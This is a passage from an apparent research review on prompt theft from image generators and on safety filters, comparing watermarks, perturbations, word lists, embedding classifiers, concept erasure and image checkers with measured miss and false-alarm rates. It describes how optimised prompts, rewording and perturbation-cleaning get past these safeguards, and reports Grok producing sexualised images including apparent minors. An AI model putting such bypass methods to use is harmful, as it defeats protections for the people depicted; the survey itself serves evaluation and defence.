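Deng and colleagues also give a theorem about how far a thief must move a picture's features to escape detection. With a one-layer detector, the distance is 2/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the detector's weight vector. The proof assumes that the detector's score has to change by 0.5, but the detector misses a picture as soon as its score drops below 0.5. A picture that scores 0.6 needs a drop of only 0.1, which takes about a fifth of the theorem's distance. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a picture will stay detectable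 after a change smaller than 2/‖w‖.

Deng and colleagues' own adaptive test contradicts the claim in their introduction that the watermark is a "reliable and resilient mechanism for tracing stolen prompts even under adaptive attack settings". They retrained PromptThief with a penalty for producing pictures that the detector recognises, and measured bit accuracy, the share of the detector's yes-or-no answers that are correct. Random guessing would score 0.5.

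| Attack | Unaltered pictures | Cropped pictures | JPEG-compressed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptThief | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| PromptThief, small penalty | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| PromptThief, larger penalty | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The claim holds up better for ordinary image processing. JPEG compression made no difference, though cropping lowered the accuracy. The adaptive test also assumes the thief can run the detector during training. A seller could keep the detector secret, but then a marketplace or a court would have to trust the seller's report of the results.

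The perturbation and the watermark also interfere with each other. The black-box perturbation lowered the watermark's bit accuracy from 0.89 to 0.57 for PromptThief's pictures and from 0.95 to 0.39 for PromptStealer's. A seller who uses both would lose most of the ability to trace copies and gain almost no protection against theft.

### Noise, puzzles and visible text

Several research groups have tested simpler defences that don't depend on any model. One adds random noise, and another covers the picture with repeated text. A third, the puzzle effect, divides the picture into a four-by-four grid and shifts the pieces slightly. PromptBase's watermark tool offers versions of the last two. The table shows results for three attacks. The PROVE column gives the DINO similarity between photographs from MS COCO and their reconstructions with FLUX.1, and the other columns give CLIP image similarity.

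| Defence | PROVE | Prometheus | Prometheus, successful thefts | PromptMiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.660 | 0.901 | 62.5% | 0.911 |
| Random noise | 0.632 | 0.887 | 58.3% | 0.903 |
| Puzzle effect | 0.635 | 0.882 | 61.1% | 0.902 |
| Visible text | 0.566 | 0.829 | 41.7% | 0.887 |
| Perturbation against CLIP | 0.654 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Perturbation against BLIP and CLIP | not tested | 0.824 | 27.8% | not tested |

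Visible text was the most effective of the simple defences in all three tests, probably because it covers part of the picture and adds unrelated content. But even with the text, PROVE scored 0.566, nearly as high as a vision-language model's plain description of an unmarked photograph (0.578). On Lexica pictures, which do have original prompts, the text lowered the similarity between PROVE's prompts and the originals only from 0.470 to 0.446.

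The perturbation against CLIP lowered PROVE's score by only 0.006. Mallick and colleagues explain that PROVE uses CLIP only to check what its vision-language model and object detector have found. If the check wrongly rejects "red collar", the prompt still includes "dog". The perturbation would probably do more damage to a method that relies on CLIP throughout. A perturbation could also target the vision-language model and the detector, but this test did not cover that.

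Zhao and colleagues did target the main models in their own attack, Prometheus. Their defence, PromptGuard, changes each colour value by at most 8/255 to minimise

0.5 · S(B(x), B(x′)) + 0.5 · S(C(x), C(x′)),

where x is the original picture, x′ is the protected one, B is the BLIP captioning model, C is CLIP and S is the cosine similarity. The defence cut the rate of successful thefts from 62.5 to 27.8 per cent. The average text similarity fell only from 0.799 to 0.774, and the drop in the success rate looks large because that average started so close to the threshold of 0.8.

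Zhao and colleagues then replaced BLIP with a larger version. The success rate rose to 67.9 per cent, higher than the 62.5 per cent without any defence, though the test was too small to make that difference reliable. They also found that nearly all of PromptGuard's effect came from BLIP, while CLIP's embeddings barely moved, which they attribute to CLIP's much larger training collection. The perturbation therefore had little effect on CLIP, which many recovery methods use, and an attacker could avoid its effect on BLIP by switching to another free captioning model.

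### One picture against every later model

Researchers first studied this problem with tools that protect photographs of faces. Users perturb their portraits before posting them, so that a face-recognition company that trains on the portraits will fail to recognise the users later. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that such tools cannot work in the long run. Once a company has copied a picture, the user can't change that copy, but the company can keep trying new models on it.

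Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that Fawkes, a tool released in July 2020 and downloaded over 500,000 times, didn't work against MagFace, a face-recognition model published eight months later. LowKey, a similar tool, failed against a version of CLIP that they had adapted to faces. OpenAI released CLIP in the same month that LowKey came out. A company that doesn't want to wait for a newer model can run the public tool on its own photographs and train a model on the altered and unaltered versions together. The retraining that overcame PromptShield works in much the same way.

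Tools meant to protect artists have similar weaknesses. Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth add perturbations to pictures to stop people from training an image generator to imitate an artist's style. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested the tools on ten artists and asked people to compare the imitations with ones made from unprotected art. Simple methods got past all three tools, including adding noise to the protected picture and then cleaning it with a standard upscaling model. Switching to a common training script weakened Glaze even without a deliberate attack. Glaze's developers responded with a version that resists these attacks, but it doesn't help pictures already published with the older one.

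Removing perturbations now takes even less skill. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary image-editing models a simple text instruction to clean protected pictures. Across eight case studies covering six protection schemes, this worked better than purpose-built attacks.

A prompt thief has another advantage over a face-recognition company because the thief can try several models, generate a picture from each recovered prompt and keep the prompt whose picture looks most like the sample. The seller learns nothing from these attempts, so they can't tell whether the protection is working.

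Even better perturbations can't stop a person from describing a picture in a prompt, because customers have to see its subject, colours and style to decide whether to buy. Models that process pictures more as people do will also be harder to fool without visibly changing the picture. Perturbations may still stop casual copying with one particular tool, which is probably the best case for using them.

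Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection*, set a more demanding standard. Protection should work against unseen models and any question about the picture, and the protected picture should look natural and let its owner restore the original. Their method, CloakDiff, edits a photograph with a diffusion model so that vision-language models can't infer private facts from it, such as the owner's age. It also hides the original inside the edited version. They report strong results on several models. But restoring the original requires only the protected picture and the hiding network, so anyone who has both could do it.

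Speed is less of an obstacle than it used to be. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, 2026) presents a model that protects a picture in about one second, while one earlier method took almost 28 minutes. The model is also trained to produce perturbations that survive JPEG compression, resizing and added noise. The method is meant to disrupt the training of a generator on someone's photographs. Prompt recovery often involves no such training, and a captioning model may not be affected.

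### Publishing less

A seller can also reveal less by showing fewer pictures, but the benefit is small for a single prompt. With several pictures from the same prompt instead of one, PromptStealer's human rating rose from 4.45 to 4.65 and its image similarity from 0.80 to 0.83, while Prometheus's text similarity rose from 0.814 to 0.840. One picture therefore already reveals most of what these methods can recover. Showing fewer samples matters more for templates, since methods such as EvoStealer rely on comparing samples.

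Small or cropped samples may protect a prompt better than perturbed ones, since a thief can't restore detail that the seller never published. A model can generate a plausible background for a cropped picture, but that background may not match the original prompt. However, buyers also see less. A seller could publish a few ordinary examples and keep the most distinctive pictures for buyers.

Private users don't need to advertise, so they can keep a picture unpublished if they want to protect its prompt. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that protection tools can make people less safe, because some people will post photographs they would otherwise have kept private. Someone who trusts a perturbation to hide a sensitive prompt could make the same mistake, especially if the file's metadata still contains the prompt.

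## Equivalent prompts and content filters

Companies that run image generators try to stop people from making sexual pictures of real people, child abuse imagery, gore and copies of protected characters. The simplest tool is a list of banned words. But very different texts can lead a generator to nearly the same picture, so a prompt can avoid every banned word and still produce a banned image. This also makes it hard to recover the exact prompt behind an image.

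### Why word lists fail

A word list checks a prompt's text, but the generator responds to the embeddings that the text encoder computes from it. Many token strings have embeddings close to that of a banned phrase, and banning tokens removes few of the possible prompts. If an operator bans 100 of CLIP's 49,152 tokens, 98.4 per cent of all eight-token prompts remain, because (49,052/49,152)⁸ is 0.984. Most of those prompts are meaningless, but an attacker needs to find only one whose embedding is close enough to that of the banned phrase.

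In 2023, Wen and colleagues reported that PEZ, their CLIP-guided search, could get Midjourney to produce a picture the company had tried to block by banning a word, and that banning more words did not stop the search. They suspected that only detectors that examine features, the vectors a model computes from text or images, could solve the problem.

Word lists also block innocent requests. The harmless prompts that Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) collected for *SafeGuider* include one about bridesmaid dresses in nude tones and one about a medical exercise with gunshot wounds. Filtering on embeddings can help. Suppose a forbidden concept has the embedding (4, 3), a prompt that avoids the banned word has (24, 7), and the dress prompt has (0, 5). The prompts' cosine similarities to the concept are 0.94 and 0.60, respectively. A word list passes the first prompt and blocks the second, while a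 filter that blocks everything above 0.8 blocks the first and passes the second. Real embeddings don't separate harmful and harmless prompts this cleanly, so researchers usually train a small classifier on them.

### Measured misses and false alarms

A filter can check the prompt, its embedding or the finished picture, and developers can also change the model itself. Qi and colleagues compared all of these defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows the share of prompts for sexual content that got past each one. People wrote the I2P prompts, often without explicit words, while the Ring-A-Bell and P4D prompts were optimised. The last column shows the share of ordinary photo captions that each filter wrongly blocked.

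| Defence | What it acts on | I2P missed | Ring-A-Bell missed | P4D missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | Prompt text | 91.0% | 25.9% | 70.2% | 1.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | Prompt text | 82.0% | 2.1% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| NSFW Text Classifier | Prompt text | 25.0% | 1.7% | 14.7% | 35.1% |
| GuardT2I | Embedding | 25.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 47.7% |
| SafeGuider | Embedding | 5.5% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
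| ESD | Model weights | 32.4% | 84.8% | 77.9% | none blocked |
| SafeGen | Model weights | 54.1% | 41.0% | 70.0% | none blocked |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | Finished picture | 40.3% | 7.4% | 28.8% | 0.6% |

The optimised sets are small. The percentages are consistent with about 243 Ring-A-Bell prompts and 218 P4D prompts, so SafeGuider probably missed no Ring-A-Bell prompts and one P4D prompt.

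Every separate filter in the table caught optimised prompts more often than I2P prompts. Researchers designed the optimised prompts to attack the generator, without trying to fool the filters. The resulting strings look unusual to a filter, whereas euphemisms look like ordinary writing. The two altered models, however, did much worse on P4D than on I2P.

### Checking the prompt text

A text filter takes little compute and runs before the generator, but it must predict what the generator will draw. The commercial services rarely blocked ordinary captions but missed most I2P prompts. The two open filters, NSFW Text Classifier and GuardT2I, caught more of the I2P prompts but blocked a third or more of the captions.

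The miss rates for I2P are probably too high. Qi and colleagues count any prompt that passes a text filter as a successful attack, whether or not the resulting picture is explicit. When they tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 without any defence, only 60 per cent of the sexual I2P prompts produced explicit pictures, so many of the "missed" prompts may have been harmless.

A service can also rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of refusing it. *DiSCO* (2026) does this without access to the generator's internals, by comparing candidate wordings with a few of the system's own safe and unsafe images. It targets prompts that pass other defences but still produce unsafe images.

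### Checking the embedding

SafeGuider classifies prompts by the vector at CLIP's end-of-text token. Qi and colleagues trained a three-layer network on these vectors from 9,275 harmless prompts, 8,585 prompts with disguised wording and 2,000 optimised prompts. The network gives each prompt a safety score between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.5 or below counts as unsafe. For an unsafe prompt, SafeGuider searches for a subset of the tokens that scores above 0.8 and has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original, so the user still gets a picture.

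In embedding space, the optimised prompts were farther from the harmless prompts than the disguised ones were, scoring 0.993 against 0.496 on a measure of the distance between two groups of vectors. GuardT2I also uses the embedding, but applies prompt inversion as a defence. A language model translates the embedding back into ordinary text, which a filter can then check.

Qi and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack. When it was optimised only to fool the detector, 7.34 per cent of prompts passed, but just 13.33 per cent of those still produced explicit pictures. The best compromise between fooling the detector and producing explicit pictures succeeded for 1.84 per cent, or about four prompts of 218. A prompt has to keep its meaning to produce the forbidden picture, and the detector detects that meaning. This is good evidence that the detector resists one optimiser, though a stronger one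 might do better, particularly since the detector uses one vector and the denoiser uses all 77.

The false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent comes from plain photo captions, which are much easier to recognise as harmless than the long prompts people type. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), of Alibaba, built a harder test for *InGuard*, with benign prompts close to the forbidden ones, such as one for a round blue robot resembling the cartoon character Doraemon. Their classifier, which uses the average of the generator's own text embeddings, raised false alarms on 3.8 to 6.6 per cent of benign prompts, depending on the generator, compared with 8.0 and 13.1 per cent for two separate text classifiers.

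When a prompt looks risky but not clearly unacceptable, InGuard removes the part of a token's embedding that points in a forbidden direction and mixes the result with the original. If the forbidden direction is (0, 1), the vector (3, 4) becomes (3, 0), and mixing 80 per cent of that with 20 per cent of the original gives (3, 0.8). This method made between 30 and 68 per cent of the unsafe pictures safe, so InGuard also needs a later check.

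### Removing concepts from the model

Concept erasure changes the generator's weights so that it no longer draws a chosen concept. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), for example, fine-tunes the model to suppress nudity. The protection is part of the downloaded model, and no separate filter has to recognise the request. But the training mostly changes how the model responds to the concept's usual names. Other prompts may still produce the same picture, which is why ESD let through 32 per cent of I2P prompts and 85 per cent of Ring-A-Bell prompts.

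*AEGIS* (2026) studies this weakness by measuring distances between the denoiser's noise predictions. One distance compares predictions for the concept before and after erasure. Another compares the altered model's predictions for the concept's original wording and for an adversarial prompt. An erasure can look strong on the first measure but still be vulnerable to an adversarial prompt that the second reveals.

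Developers can also leave unsafe pictures out of the training data, but this does not eliminate unsafe output. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained generators on data with different shares of unsafe images. After 100,000 steps, about 25.5 per cent of outputs were unsafe when 9.6 per cent of the training images were unsafe, 20 per cent when 1.21 per cent were, and 15.6 per cent when none were. However, "none" here means that a classifier called LlavaGuard found none, and another classifier, LlamaGuard-3, flagged 12.5 per cent of the images that LlavaGuard had passed. Some of the remaining unsafe output may come from such images, and some from the model's ability to combine harmless things into unsafe images.

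A third option is to retrain the text encoder. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) replaces the CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL with a safety-trained version and reports the lowest average rate of harmful pictures among the methods it compares.

All of these protections are weaker once the weights are public. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child abuse imagery, notes that users can easily reverse fine-tuned safeguards, and that nobody can moderate what a downloaded model produces. It also notes that testing is difficult because most organisations have no lawful access to such imagery, and those that do have no public benchmark for their classifiers.

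### Checking the picture

A filter that checks the generated image does not depend on the prompt's wording, so an optimised prompt helps only if the resulting image also passes the check. According to *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker compares the image's CLIP embedding with those of 17 sensitive concepts and flags the image if it is too close to any of them. The checker mainly covers sexual content, and in Qi and colleagues' test it missed 94 per cent of the Ring-A-Bell prompts for other themes, such as violence.

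*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three checkers with the joint verdict of two people on 400 generated pictures. The Stable Diffusion checker matched their verdict on 59.0 per cent, a classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5 per cent, and OpenAI's Moderation API on 89.2 per cent. OpenAI's text filter, which was given only the prompt, scored much lower in the table above.

False-alarm rates vary even more than miss rates. The Stable Diffusion checker blocked 0.6 per cent of images generated from ordinary captions, whereas *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) cites rates of up to 99 per cent on harmless images for existing safety filters and nudity detectors. The 99 per cent figure presumably comes from images chosen to be difficult.

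A picture also lacks context, so a checker may detect a woman in swimwear but have no way to determine that she is a real person who never agreed to the image. *FVH-Bench* (2026) tests current checkers on a related gap, pictures that don't look shocking but cause harm through how they are used.

Waiting for the finished picture wastes computing time, so InGuard checks halfway. Its generators work on a latent x_t, where t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished latent, and at each step the network estimates the direction v from noise to picture. The program can then predict the end result at once:

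predicted latent = x_t + (1 - t) × v.

If a latent value is 4 at t = 0.25 and v is 8, the predicted final value is 4 + 0.75 × 8 = 10. A classifier checks this prediction and stops the generator if it detects forbidden content. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was only 0.3 to 1.7 points below that of a check on the finished picture, and stopping early avoided at least half of the steps.

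The full InGuard system gave a safe result for 97.9 to 98.8 per cent of test prompts, counting blocked requests as safe. A conventional pair of text and image filters did about as well (97.0 to 98.8 per cent) but blocked 9 to 11 per cent of harmless requests, while InGuard blocked or altered only 3 to 5 per cent. Alibaba's researchers trained and tested InGuard on data from the same pipeline and did not test it against adaptive attacks.

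### Several checks at once

OpenAI publishes the most detailed figures on a commercial service in its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0. The company tested the service with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, had a language model grade the pictures, and counted how many of the violating ones each check would have stopped. The service also has a thinking mode, in which the model reasons and uses tools before it draws.

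| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violating pictures before the checks | 685 of 3,112 (22.0%) | 464 of 6,944 (6.7%) |
| Prompt check would catch | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Image check would catch | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Either check would catch | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violating pictures that get through | 27 | 58 |

The prompt check and the image check miss some of the same pictures. In standard mode the prompt check caught 77 per cent of all violating pictures, but only 69 per cent (60 of 87) of those the image check missed. The checks look worse in thinking mode, but there the model first turns many bad requests into safe pictures, so the violating ones that remain are probably harder to recognise. In both modes, just under 0.9 per cent of prompts ended in an unsafe picture.

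OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) reports rates of 1.09 per cent for the larger of two new models and 1.41 per cent for the faster one, on a test where Images 2.0 scored 1.64 per cent. None of the differences is statistically significant. The larger model's rate was 0.52 per cent for sexual content and 2.86 per cent for help with wrongdoing, which is harder to see in a picture.

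Neither card reports how often the checks refuse legitimate requests, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives such figures. On test conversations based on human attackers' attempts, letting the chat model refuse requests as well cut unsafe output from 4.5 to 2.9 per cent but raised wrong refusals from 5.9 to 14.4 per cent. On prompts meant to resemble real use, wrong refusals were only 0.4 per cent without chat model refusals and 0.7 per cent with them.

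Even low error rates produce many mistakes when a filter handles billions of requests. Mediasat's *OpenAI's new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools. At that volume, a filter that wrongly refused 0.4 per cent of requests would block about 16 million a week. If one request in a thousand were as hostile as the test prompts, a filter that missed 1.09 per cent of them would let through about 44,000 unsafe images a week.

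### Auditing with inverted and optimised prompts

Developers use the same searches to find weaknesses before others do. After a concept is erased from a model, the model may no longer respond to the concept's name but still be able to draw it, so a test that uses only the name would miss this. An optimised prompt gives a better idea of what the model can still produce. Such tests now include adversarial prompts as standard, alongside plain and paraphrased ones, as in *Semantic Surgery* (2025).

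Someone with access to the model's internals can search beyond typed prompts. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) tests erased models with text prompts, learned embeddings (a form of soft prompt) and starting latents recovered by inverting an image. The last two show whether the knowledge is still in the model, even if no typed prompt reaches it. They matter less to a company that only offers a web form than to one that publishes its weights. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) examines the model's internal vectors using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split those vectors into many separate features.

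Inversion also produces realistic test prompts. For InGuard's test set, a vision-language model wrote English and Chinese prompts to recreate real pictures from the internet. The 10,000 prompts are graded by severity, and the harmless ones let developers measure false alarms on the same scale. The set's coverage is limited to what the source pictures show.

Audit results can be used to train the defence, as the 2,000 optimised prompts in SafeGuider's training data were. Audits can also cover more than forbidden content. One version of PEZ, for example, searches for prompts that expose hidden biases.

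### When a language model replaces CLIP

Most attacks in this literature target CLIP, but the leading open generators now process prompts with a language model. *InGuard* ran older test sets on five such generators without safeguards and counted the pornographic prompts that led to pictures an AI judge flagged.

| Prompts | Z-Image-Turbo | Qwen-Image-2512 | HunyuanImage-2.1 | FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | InternVL-U |
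|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion (optimised) | 11% | 3% | 26% | 1% | 5% |
| Ring-A-Bell (optimised) | 50% | 45% | 60% | 53% | 45% |
| I2P (written by people) | 16% | 4% | 13% | 3% | 4% |
| InGuard's descriptions of real pictures | 64% | 52% | 77% | 31% | 47% |

MMA-Diffusion's strings lost most of their effectiveness, as expected for text optimised for another encoder. Ring-A-Bell's strings remained more effective. Azure's text filter caught 98 per cent of these in Qi and colleagues' test, so many probably contain recognisable explicit words that a language model can also process. Plain descriptions, which needed no optimisation, did best on four of the five generators.

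The new encoders also help the defender. InGuard's embedding classifier was more accurate than both separate text classifiers on all five generators, although it adds at most 16 million parameters, compared with at least 182 million for the text classifiers. The approach needs retraining for each encoder. When Qi and colleagues moved SafeGuider to FLUX.1, they reused the detector for its CLIP encoder but had to train a new one for T5. The success rate of Ring-A-Bell prompts then fell from 96 to 0.4 per cent.

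Nobody has shown that language-model encoders resist attacks designed for them. InGuard lists robustness to adversarial rewriting as future work. A model that understands instructions also lets attackers describe, hint or negotiate in normal sentences, which CLIP did not.

### Documented misuse in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent case involved Grok, xAI's chatbot, which users can address in public on X. Gilmour (2026), in *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*, reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that 23,000 of these images appeared to show children. A separate study by AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December 2025 and New Year's Day. Computer Weekly reports that 53 per cent of the images AI Forensics examined contained people in "minimal attire".

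A statement defending Grok, quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), said that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" may sometimes have unexpected results. This is a poor explanation for most of the images, because millions of pictures in a few weeks point to ordinary users making ordinary requests. X's response also points to this, since it blocked a type of edit, putting real people in revealing clothing, rather than a type of text. The block did not cover every version of the tool, and on 15 January users in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make pictures of real people in swimwear. Ofcom (2026), the British regulator, welcomed the change but kept its investigation of X open.

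Other misuse involved no filter. My Lovely AI, the source of the leaked explicit prompts, was a service for making explicit images. People who run an open model at home can also enter any prompt they want.

A case involving OpenAI's ChatGPT comes closer to an attack. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake…* reports that in 2026 Mindgard, a British security firm, got gory and sexualised pictures from ChatGPT by slightly changing a widely shared instruction. The instruction was readable and did not ask for such content, so a word list or a detector of odd strings would have found little to flag. OpenAI added protections, but Mindgard said small changes to the wording still got past them.

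Public cases probably understate the role of optimised prompts, because a person who gets a single picture past a filter leaves no public trace and providers do not publish their logs. Even so, Grok's provider would have prevented far more harm in January 2026 by refusing plain requests to undress people than by looking for unreadable prompts.
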